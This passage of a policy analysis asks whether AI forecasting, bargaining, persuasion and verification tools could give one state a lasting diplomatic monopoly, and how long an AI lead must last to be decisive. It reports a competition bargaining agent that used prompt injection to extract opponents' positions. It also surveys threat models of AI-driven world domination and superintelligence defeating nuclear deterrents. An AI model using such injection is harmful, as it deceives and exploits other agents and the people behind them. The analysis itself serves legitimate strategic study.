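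The claim of parity with superforecasters is disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and that ForecastBench has extrapolated from them ever since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that entrants see the current market price on market questions, so they can do well by copying it. By 11 August, 442 entrants had scored worse than the price they saw, and none had beaten it after Dominus allowed for the number of entrants tested. The superforecasters had not beaten it either.

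These objections matter less to the question of a monopoly, which depends on how the systems compare with one another. Several organisations have systems of about the same quality, whether or not any of them matches the best people.

Metaculus, a forecasting site, compared bots with people more directly in the first months of 2026. It ran a tournament for 173 bots, most of them entered by outside developers, and had a team of ten professional forecasters answer 99 of the same questions. The combined forecasts of the best bots scored 1.25 points below those of the professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots had been 20 points behind. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. An AI won the Metaculus Cup that September, but the human entrants may have been weaker than the professionals.

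Ordinary users can already get a forecast on demand. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes Autocast, a Metaculus tool that will forecast almost any question. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) advertises a small forecasting model that runs on a single AI chip in the customer's own cloud, so a government could use such a model without telling an outside company what it was asking. The claims about the model's accuracy come from the company selling it.

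### Is it the model or the software?

Metaculus gave 65 of its own bots the same instructions and news service, so that they differed mainly in the model. Their *peer score* measures how much better a forecast is than the other entrants' forecasts on the same question. The five best were:

| Model | Average peer score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.3 | 7.2 to 15.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.9 | 6.4 to 11.5 |
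| GPT-5.2 | 8.6 | 5.1 to 12.1 |
| o3 | 8.5 | 5.2 to 11.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.2 | 3.8 to 10.6 |

The fifth-best bot used DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, so anyone could have built it. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which combines eleven Metaculus analyses, estimates that the best models gain about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, DeepSeek's deficit of 4.1 points equals four and a half months of progress, close to the general lag for open-weight models. This estimate of the lag is very rough, because the intervals overlap and GPT-5.1 beat its successor.

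Good software is worth somewhat more than that. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with elaborate software beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points, equivalent to about 5.5 to 12 months of model progress. So a follower with good software and a six-month-old model could match a rival that simply asked the newest model, but a serious leader would have good software too.

Software also seems to matter more than it used to. Plain bots regularly finished in the top ten in earlier Metaculus tournaments, and one came first, but none made the top ten in spring 2026.

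But a follower can write good software quickly. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the builders of the top ten bots in autumn 2025 spent from less than 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work on them. The best open-source bot came 11th of 173 in spring 2026, and anyone can copy its code. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* tested 33 features of the bots and their builders, including the number of sources and the cost per question, and found none reliably linked to the score. The strongest link was with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast, and even that could be chance with so many features tested. Team size made no apparent difference. With only about 40 bots, the survey could have missed a moderate effect, but a large team and budget are clearly not essential.

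Most of the performance therefore probably comes from the model, while the software adds an advantage of some months. A state without access to the best closed models might also close part of the gap by training an open-weight model on past questions. The startup Mantic trained an OpenAI open-weight model this way and it matched Gemini 3 Pro, although the test used questions whose answers were already known.

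### Does private data improve forecasts?

AI forecasting systems depend heavily on current information. In one test on live questions, cited in *AI forecasting in 2026*, removing a system's access to search made its error 3.6 times as large. But these systems can use ordinary commercial search, since no search provider gave a consistent advantage over three seasons.

Some startups look for an advantage in data that others lack. Mantic gives its system specialist datasets from behind paywalls, and Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to determine whom to trust. Hindustan Times says it is unclear whether such data is decisive. A rival could also buy or rebuild both.

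Secret government data would be harder to get, and the best evidence on its value predates these systems. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting competition on world events. The winning team, whose volunteers used public information, was more accurate than an internal market of intelligence analysts with access to classified material as well. This suggests that secret data adds little on the kind of question that newspapers cover, although later researchers attributed part of the difference to better ways of combining the volunteers' forecasts.

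A negotiator may need information that isn't public. Before Japan accepted the six-to-ten ratio in 1921, Hughes's codebreakers read a telegram that told him something he couldn't have learned from newspapers. Private data probably helps most when it contains the answer, or something close to it, and least when the forecaster has to weigh many public facts.

It is also hard to tell who leads on the conditional questions that matter in talks, because good tests hardly exist. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a civilisation-building strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what would have happened. They can't do that with real elections or treaties. Until such tests are established, a government might have the best system for these questions or be well behind without knowing it.

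### Bargaining software is easy to write

In 2022 Meta's AI negotiator Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private and often break them. It finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Meta published the code and trained parameters, giving up whatever monopoly it had.

Building Cicero took a team of specialists, but entrants in a later competition only had to write instructions for an existing model. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), a team led from MIT, recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write these instructions for *Advancing AI Negotiations*. The resulting agents bargained with one another about 120,000 times over a rental agreement, a job offer or the price of a chair. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from their instructions.

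Agents told to be friendly reached more deals but got less out of each one, while agents told to be domineering got more from the deals they made. The agent that extracted the most value used prompt injection to make opponents reveal their positions. Other agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with, which ruined its overall ranking.

Before each negotiation, the best all-round agent followed instructions to work out its goals, value each item, set a walk-away price, consider what the other side wanted and choose a strategy. It also had safeguards to keep its preparation notes from its opponent. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for the value it claimed and the top 1% for the total value it created.

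Those steps come straight from negotiation textbooks. After a practice round, entrants had five days to test and submit their final instructions, so a rival with the same model could probably write something comparable within weeks. Prompt injection would be an especially fragile advantage because the other side receives the text containing the attack, and each use gives them a chance to find it and build a defence. The best all-round agent's author had already built one.

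In Anthropic's office market, by contrast, different models had the same instructions, and the stronger model got better prices. The two experiments show that the model and the instructions each matter on their own, but not which matters more, because they used different measures. A follower could copy leaked instructions in minutes but might wait months for an equal model.

Neither experiment was much like a treaty negotiation, and *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) gives a reason for caution about extrapolating from such tests. It compared nine agent designs in a market where several sellers' agents competed for scarce demand. One agent that had learned by trial and error in isolated negotiations closed far fewer deals once it had rivals. Training it against rivals fixed that problem, but the agent then failed because its inputs in use differed from those in training.

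A foreign ministry could have a bargaining agent that wins every rehearsal but does badly in real talks. Records of real negotiations would help the ministry find and fix such failures, which makes the records more valuable than the software. Experience could add more to a front-runner's advantage in bargaining than in forecasting, because anyone can practise forecasting on thousands of public questions.

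### Persuasion and mediation

AI systems from several companies can already persuade people better than experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a chat. AI moved them by about 14 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, who included four world champions. In the fourth, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with professional fundraisers.

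The systems came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and most were ordinary commercial models. Nobody has a monopoly on AI persuasion at this level, though a state that depends on a foreign supplier could still lose access. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could also decide which positions their models will argue for.

The advantage came largely from speed. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did exactly as well as debaters who had spent eight hours studying the AI that beat them. This advantage might mostly disappear in face-to-face talks, where everyone speaks at human speed. The effect of AI also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, among the people who answered again. None of the human persuaders was a professional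 negotiator, and a diplomat with fixed instructions is probably harder to persuade than a member of the public.

An AI mediator looks for wording that a whole group can accept. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, described in *Science* in 2024, asks each member of a small group for a written opinion on a political question. One model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the statement predicted to win a vote among the members, asks them for criticisms, and revises it. In a study with 5,734 participants in total, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants, paid to write well, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with professional diplomats.

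A rival could probably build a similar mediator within months, because the paper explains the method and general models have improved greatly since it was published. A monopoly on a mediator would probably be worth little anyway, because both parties have to accept its use.

### Which verification tools exist?

A follower that can buy satellite images can probably quickly match a leader's software for finding weapons in them. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri trained a model to find surface-to-air missile sites in south-eastern China. The model searched about 90,000 square kilometres in 42 minutes and was roughly as accurate as human analysts, who would need about 60 hours.

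The same is true for detecting nuclear tests. The organisation preparing for the 1996 test-ban treaty collects data from a worldwide network, which is planned to include 170 seismic stations, and shares them with the treaty's signatories. In 2013, Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth published NET-VISA, a program that infers which events most likely caused the signals recorded at many stations. It missed about 60% fewer events than the automatic system then in use. The software is public and the data are open to nearly every government, so the hard part was building the network, which was still not quite complete almost thirty years after the treaty. The US Air Force also runs its own sensors, and the United States does not have to share everything they record.

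Tools for checking agreements about AI are at a much earlier stage.

| Purpose | What exists | What is only designed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weapons from orbit | Models that search satellite images | A treaty checked by satellites without inspectors |
| Detecting nuclear tests | A shared network and AI analysis of its data | On-site inspections, which need the treaty to enter into force |
| Monitoring nuclear plants | Euratom's model for filtering camera footage | Systems that could replace the inspectors |
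| Checking AI development | Chips that can sign a report on their own firmware and settings | Re-running declared work and recording a data centre's network traffic |

Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, can produce such a signed report, which lets a customer check that nobody has tampered with the chip's firmware. But a report about one chip doesn't show how many other chips a country has, or whether it is using them to train a model it promised not to train. An inspector would need declarations, devices that both sides trusted, and access to data centres. For these tools, the leader's technical head start probably matters less than the years of negotiation before anyone could install them.

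### Secret use and disclosure

A forecaster can help a negotiator without the other side seeing its forecasts, and a foreign ministry doesn't need to place bets to use them. Businesses can also keep their use private, but some use forecasts in ways that others can notice. A co-founder of Preseen told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and these funds' trades move prices. Another Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, a gain that is hard to keep secret.

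A bargaining aid can stay equally secret if it only advises a human. A delegate that writes to the other side reveals more, because a rival could in principle train a model on its messages. But diplomatic talks produce too little text for that to work well. A negotiation with a thousand 300-token messages produces 300,000 tokens, while DeepSeek used an estimated 4 billion to train smaller models on R1's outputs. To match that, the rival would need records of more than 13,000 such negotiations. It is more likely to notice from the messages that the other side is using AI and start building its own.

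Whether a government can keep a verification tool secret depends on whom it needs to convince. A government that only wants to know whether its rival is cheating can analyse satellite images in private. To accuse the rival in public, or to persuade a treaty body, it has to show some evidence, as the United States did over North Korea in 1993. Sometimes it can hide the tool and reveal only a location, which others can check with commercial images. That wouldn't work for a faint seismic signal or the pattern of traffic inside a data centre.

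A monopoly on a verification tool would defeat the tool's purpose, because the inspected state has the strongest reason to reject a finding and would probably want to examine the tool itself. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to check that containers held weapons plutonium. It measured secret properties of the material but displayed only a red or green light. Both governments had to be able to inspect the equipment, because the Russians needed to know that it would not leak secrets and the Americans needed to know that it could not falsely show green.

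Sharing a verification tool can make it easier to fool, because a state that knows exactly how a model recognises missile launchers can experiment with camouflage until the model misses them. The holder might therefore share one version for joint inspections and keep a better one for its own intelligence. The better version could then stay exclusive for as long as any other secret method of analysis, even as the shared one spread by agreement.

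### Could secret data outlast the lead in models?

The best case for a long monopoly is that the model is easier for rivals to get than the intelligence it draws on. A rival may download an equally good model within months, but it would still lack the holder's intercepted messages, diplomatic archives and spy satellites. If those are what make the tool useful, the holder could keep its advantage long after others match the model.

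Better models could even increase this advantage. Suppose one government has 10 million intercepted documents and its rival has 1 million, but each has only enough analysts to read 100,000. The extra documents are of little use. If both get the same AI system and it can read everything, the first government has ten times as much to work with. These numbers are invented, and the last million documents are probably less valuable than the first. But Euratom's inspectors had a similar problem with their camera footage, and a rival with the same software would not have had that footage.

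Some kinds of data would probably stay exclusive longer than others. Archives are the least secure, because someone can copy them all at once. In 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables. Each party to past talks also has its own record of what everyone said, so an archive is less exclusive when the rival is a government that took part in the talks than when it is an outsider. A rival that took part would still lack the private side of the record, such as concessions that the archive's owner considered but never offered.

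Intercepts are more valuable, but they lose value with age, and the supply can stop overnight, as it did with Soviet messages in 1948. Forecasting models also get worse as their information ages. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about a fifth over four years. A stolen archive would therefore be a poor substitute for a continuing supply.

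An advantage in sensors would probably last longest, because a thief can't copy a satellite. The Soviet Union took six years to match the American KH-11 satellite, even though it had the manual for four of those years. Commercial images now cover much of what treaty verification needs, so the advantage is limited to tasks that require sharper images, faster delivery or data from places no company can reach.

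Most of these advantages already exist without AI. A government with better satellites and codebreakers has long learned more about its rivals, and a new tool would let it use that information more fully. To do that, it would have to run the model on machines secure enough for classified data, and open-weight models make this easier for every government. Once several states can do it, the one with the best secret data could keep a lead for many years, but its rivals would also have working tools.

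## How large and how lasting must an AI lead be to be decisive?

Published estimates of the lead an AI developer would need to dominate everyone else run from a few months to about three years. Nearly all assume that AI first makes technological progress many times faster. A lead that decides the terms of a treaty could be much smaller and shorter, because a negotiator needs the advantage only until the terms are settled.

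By Bostrom's definition, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A cautious leader could have such an advantage and never use it. The standard is very demanding. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still could not impose the governments it wanted. He also describes a lesser advantage, with which a country can bargain better but must still compromise. A monopoly on a bargaining tool would normally give its holder this lesser kind of advantage.

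### Bostrom's race between the lag and the transition

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the follower's lag behind the leader with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. His table of past technology races suggests lags of a few months to a few years. The leader will probably finish the transition before anyone else starts if it takes days, but several projects will probably go through it together if it takes decades.

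He also gives an example between these extremes. Suppose AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A follower six months behind the leader would reach the point where its AI contributes more than people do in month 15, three months after the leader's AI became strongly superintelligent.

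If the follower trailed by four to eight months, the lag measured for open-weight models in 2026, it would reach that point one to five months after the leader had finished. But OpenAI matched Claude Mythos Preview in about three weeks, and a follower that close would be well into the transition before the leader completed it. A leader could therefore have a decisive lead over a rival state but not over a competing company.

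The weak point is the twelve-month figure, which Bostrom chose as an illustration. Nobody has observed such a transition, and a superintelligent system would still need time to turn its ideas into weapons or factories.

### Kokotajlo's thirty years, divided by ten to a hundred

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that even gradual progress could produce a decisive lead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then claims that, several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would have had a huge advantage over the armies of 1910. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, the equivalent lead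 in a faster world is

30 years / 10 = 3 years, or

30 years / 100 = 0.3 years, which is under four months.

Kokotajlo thought leads of this size were fairly common in technology, and he gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage.

The 30-year figure is a guess by someone who says he is not a historian. If the Germany of 1939 had existed in 1910, it might have struggled to find enough fuel for its tanks and aircraft. The figure also applies to a great power that already makes up a large part of the world economy, and a company would presumably need a longer lead.

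Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) explains that he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If everyone's research then becomes ten times as fast, the rivals find 1,000 ideas a year and need less than four months to discover the same 300. By Kokotajlo's arithmetic, a decisive lead would still have to be three years long, so the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas, ten times as many as it has.

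He compares AI developers to two cars to show when a lead lasts. Identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, although the distance between them grows. If a strong wind starts pushing both cars at once, the second car covers that distance in less time, so the gap in seconds shrinks. Research that everyone can use is like the wind. If each developer instead advances through research done with its own secret AI, which is like the car's engine, the lag can stay fixed while the capability gap grows.

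The argument now depends on how much of the speed-up the leader keeps to itself. Kokotajlo still thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage, but he offers no evidence for that figure. Anthropic has unreleased models, which suggests that some of the present speed-up is private, but its competitors have unreleased models too.

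On his scale, today's lags would be worth 30 years only if progress were 45 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution for an eight-month lead, or 90 times as fast for a four-month lead.

### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, when he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

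Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20-to-30-year lead he attributes to the coalition. For a one-year lead to match it, progress would have to be 20 to 30 times as fast as normal. He thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough if AI improves itself very rapidly, because that could be the gap between human-level systems and much better ones.

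Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy does not show that a similar lead would be decisive against China or Russia. Aschenbrenner recognises this and argues that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. Better sensors might find submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. But the defence would have to be almost perfect. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles, but if the rest had carried nuclear warheads, about three would have got through.

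The coalition had also had time to build its advantage. The F-117 entered service more than seven years before the war, so by then the United States had squadrons of stealth aircraft and trained pilots. A state with a two-year lead in designing weapons might spend most of that time building them. The coalition won easily but left Saddam Hussein in power.

### Could one economy outgrow all the others?

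A country could also come to dominate through economic size alone, if its economy grew faster than others. Tom Davidson of Forethought made this argument in 2025, and *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for Rand, cites it.

A fixed lag matters more as growth speeds up. Suppose all economies follow the same path, the leader is L years ahead, and output doubles every D years. The leader's output is then

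2^(L/D)

times what it would be if it were level with the followers. The table takes a lead of six months.

| Time for output to double | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 2% |
| 1 year | 41% |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries together produce about three times as much. With a six-month lead over all of them, it would outproduce them only if output doubled in less than four months, which means growing about ninefold in a year. With a three-year lead, doubling every 23 months would be enough.

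Even the slower of these rates, about 44% a year, is far faster than any large economy has grown, although robots that build more robots might make it possible. The calculation also assumes that the lag stays constant while growth accelerates. By Kokotajlo's corrected reasoning, the lag would shrink if much of the acceleration came from research that everyone can use.

### When a head start compounds in Rand's model

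Sytsma's report models when a temporary lead grows and when it disappears. He defines a *decisive economic advantage* as one where feedback within the economy keeps widening the gap until the follower can't restore the balance in any useful time. His model tracks the gap between a leading bloc and a following bloc in AI quality, AI adoption, and computing hardware.

Call the quality gap x and the usage gap z. Once the initial head start has faded, and if there is plenty of hardware, the gaps change at these rates:

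change in x = −a·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x − c·z

Here a and c measure how quickly the follower catches up in quality and usage. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use. If the follower tends to catch up on both, the gaps still grow whenever

β × ρ > a × c.

Sytsma describes one case in which both catch-up rates are 0.2 and both feedback terms are 0.9. The product of the feedback terms is 0.81 and the product of the catch-up rates is 0.04, so the lead grows. In another case, both catch-up rates are 0.25 and the feedback terms are 0.05 and 0.1. The feedback product is then 0.005, which is smaller than the catch-up product of 0.0625, so the lead disappears.

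The lead can compound in two other ways. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, a becomes negative and the quality gap becomes self-reinforcing. If hardware is scarce, a richer leader can buy more of it, use more AI, learn from that use and become richer still. A chip shortage would at first hold the leader back, but it could later keep out a follower that can't afford to invest as much.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the results after 20 years, with each range covering fast and slow investment.

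| Head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 34–38% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 27–33% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 23–34% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 16–21% | 58–62% |

Lengthening the head start from three months to two years barely changes how often the gap closes. It mainly makes the growing gaps larger. In this model, a lead is decisive because of the feedback that follows it, and even three months can be enough. But a growing gap doesn't always make the leader dominant. In the simulations where the gap stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

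The percentages are a poor guide to how likely any of this is. Sytsma drew the quality feedback evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive, and AI progress fed itself, in about five runs out of eight. This feedback was present in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. The upper limit comes from

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

The 1.4 is the recent yearly growth rate of AI software on a logarithmic scale, and the 4 is how many times faster automated research might make it. The 0.5 is the share of software progress that matters for the wider economy. The 0.25 is the share of the extra progress that rivals fail to copy. Sytsma simply assumes this last value, although how much progress would leak to rivals is one of the main questions in dispute.

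At the fastest catch-up rate the model allows, a quality gap would halve in 2.3 years. That seems slow, given that AI developers have repeatedly matched a rival's breakthrough within months, though matching an old AI system is easier than closing the gap with a leader that keeps improving. The model also leaves out alliances, treats AI as a perfect substitute for human workers and measures income rather than military power.

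Even a leader that becomes dominant takes years to do so. In a blog post with the same title as the report, Sytsma gives a median time to reach the 100-fold gap of about ten years when AI improves itself and 14.5 years when it doesn't, though a few cases with self-improving AI take only three. The follower therefore has time to respond, but responding is much less effective when AI improves itself. Sytsma simulated strong restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware, starting when the leader was already five times as rich as the follower. The restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap within 20 years in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI and in 12% of the cases with it.

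### Would rivals let it happen?

A state that expects to lose everything to a rival's AI has a strong reason to stop the project first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They could begin with spying and covert interference, escalate to cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. The paper calls the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

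*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to build superintelligence also shows why racing is dangerous. If superintelligence would destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, that rival might rationally risk a limited war to prevent its development. Katzke and Futerman think a state can avoid this danger only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they could still win. If progress is gradual, they expect other states to keep up and no decisive military advantage to appear.

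At present, what matters most is whether rivals believe they can still win the race. A rival that is six months behind may prefer to spend its money on catching up. One that is three years behind and losing ground has much more reason to attack, so a long lead could be harder to hold than a short one.

History only partly supports this objection. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Neither target could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but the United States and China now both can. Sabotage is also hard to time, because the attacker has to recognise the decisive project before it succeeds. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic had kept a better model unreleased for at least three months, which is concerning if a few months can be decisive.

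Followers could also join forces. By the rough formula for chip shortages, a rival with a quarter of the leader's computing power would be about seven months behind. If two such rivals pooled their chips, they would be just over three months behind. Kokotajlo argues that an alliance for AI research is harder to run than a trade bloc, because progress depends on small groups talking face to face and secrets have to stay inside the alliance. But allies could help each other without fully merging their laboratories. One government could give another a finished model, which takes hours to copy.

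The broadest objection is that technologies usually spread before anyone can dominate with them. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out drawings and expertise. American companies later lost their dominance in semiconductors. In AI, DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months despite American export controls.

The history of diffusion is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months will be decisive at today's pace. It is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research, because the British could not use steam engines to quickly invent better ones, as the leader could with AI. Kokotajlo also points out that much more leaks from an entire economy than from a single laboratory, so the history is weaker evidence if the leader's AI improves itself in secret.

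### Leads measured in months and treaties measured in years

These estimates concern AI that transforms weapons or whole economies. A lead in AI for bargaining probably wouldn't compound in the same way. In Sytsma's model, wide use improves the technology, but even a long negotiation produces very little text to train on. Winning a concession on warheads also doesn't give the winner more computer chips.

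A lead used for bargaining therefore has to be useful while it lasts, but arms negotiations usually last longer than the lags between AI developers. The last column shows how many six-month lags would fit into each negotiation.

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | Length of talks | Six-month lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | November 1921 | February 1922 | 12 weeks | About half of one |
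| First US–Soviet strategic arms agreements (SALT I) | November 1969 | May 1972 | 2 years 6 months | 5 |
| Second strategic arms treaty (SALT II) | November 1972 | June 1979 | 6 years 7 months | 13 |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) | November 1981 | December 1987 | 6 years | 12 |
| First strategic arms reduction treaty (START I) | June 1982 | July 1991 | 9 years 1 month | 18 |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | January 1994 | September 1996 | 2 years 8 months | 5 |
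| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | 11 months | Nearly 2 |

The median length of the talks is two years and eight months. In talks of that length, a rival six months behind would match the tool the leader brought to the first session less than a fifth of the way through. The leader would still be ahead because it would have a better tool by then, but it would no longer have a monopoly on tools as good as the original. One side could expect to have the same tool to itself throughout only at a conference as short as the one in Washington.

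However, negotiations move at an uneven pace. In Washington, Japan agreed to a smaller fleet less than two weeks after its government told its delegate he could give way. An advantage that lasted only those two weeks could have affected the result as much as one that lasted all year. An agreement can also preserve the result long after the advantage has gone. The Washington limits stayed in force until the end of 1936, nearly fifteen years after the signing, even though the United States had closed Yardley's bureau in 1929.

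A government with weaker AI can respond by stalling negotiations. The Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in November 1983, in protest at new American missiles in Europe, and returned in March 1985. That break of sixteen months is twice the longest lag usually measured for open-weight models in 2026, so a follower that stalled as long would return with a tool at least as good as the one its opponent had when the talks stopped. But a government can only stall for this reason if it knows the other side has a better tool, and the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's office market didn't notice their disadvantage.

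The value of a lead in forecasting tools depends less on the length of the talks. A government can use such a tool in private to decide whether to open negotiations or which offer to make first, and the lead only has to last until it makes that decision. A strategy that a ministry worked out with an exclusive tool in January could also still be useful in June, unless circumstances had changed.

Verification usually starts only once a treaty has entered into force, which took ten months after signature for New START and more than three years for START I. With a delay as long as START I's, a state that was six months ahead in software at signature would probably lose its monopoly on that version long before the first inspection.

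For agreements about AI itself, the length of a decisive lead also sets a deadline for verification. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that broke the agreement could pull ahead too quickly. Katzke and Futerman disagree because they think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project apart from ordinary civilian AI. Both positions depend on how soon the other parties could detect a violation and respond. If a lead of under four months is decisive, inspectors who need six months to confirm a violation will be too late. If a lead must last three years to be decisive, the other parties would still have two and a half years after confirmation to stop the project or catch up.
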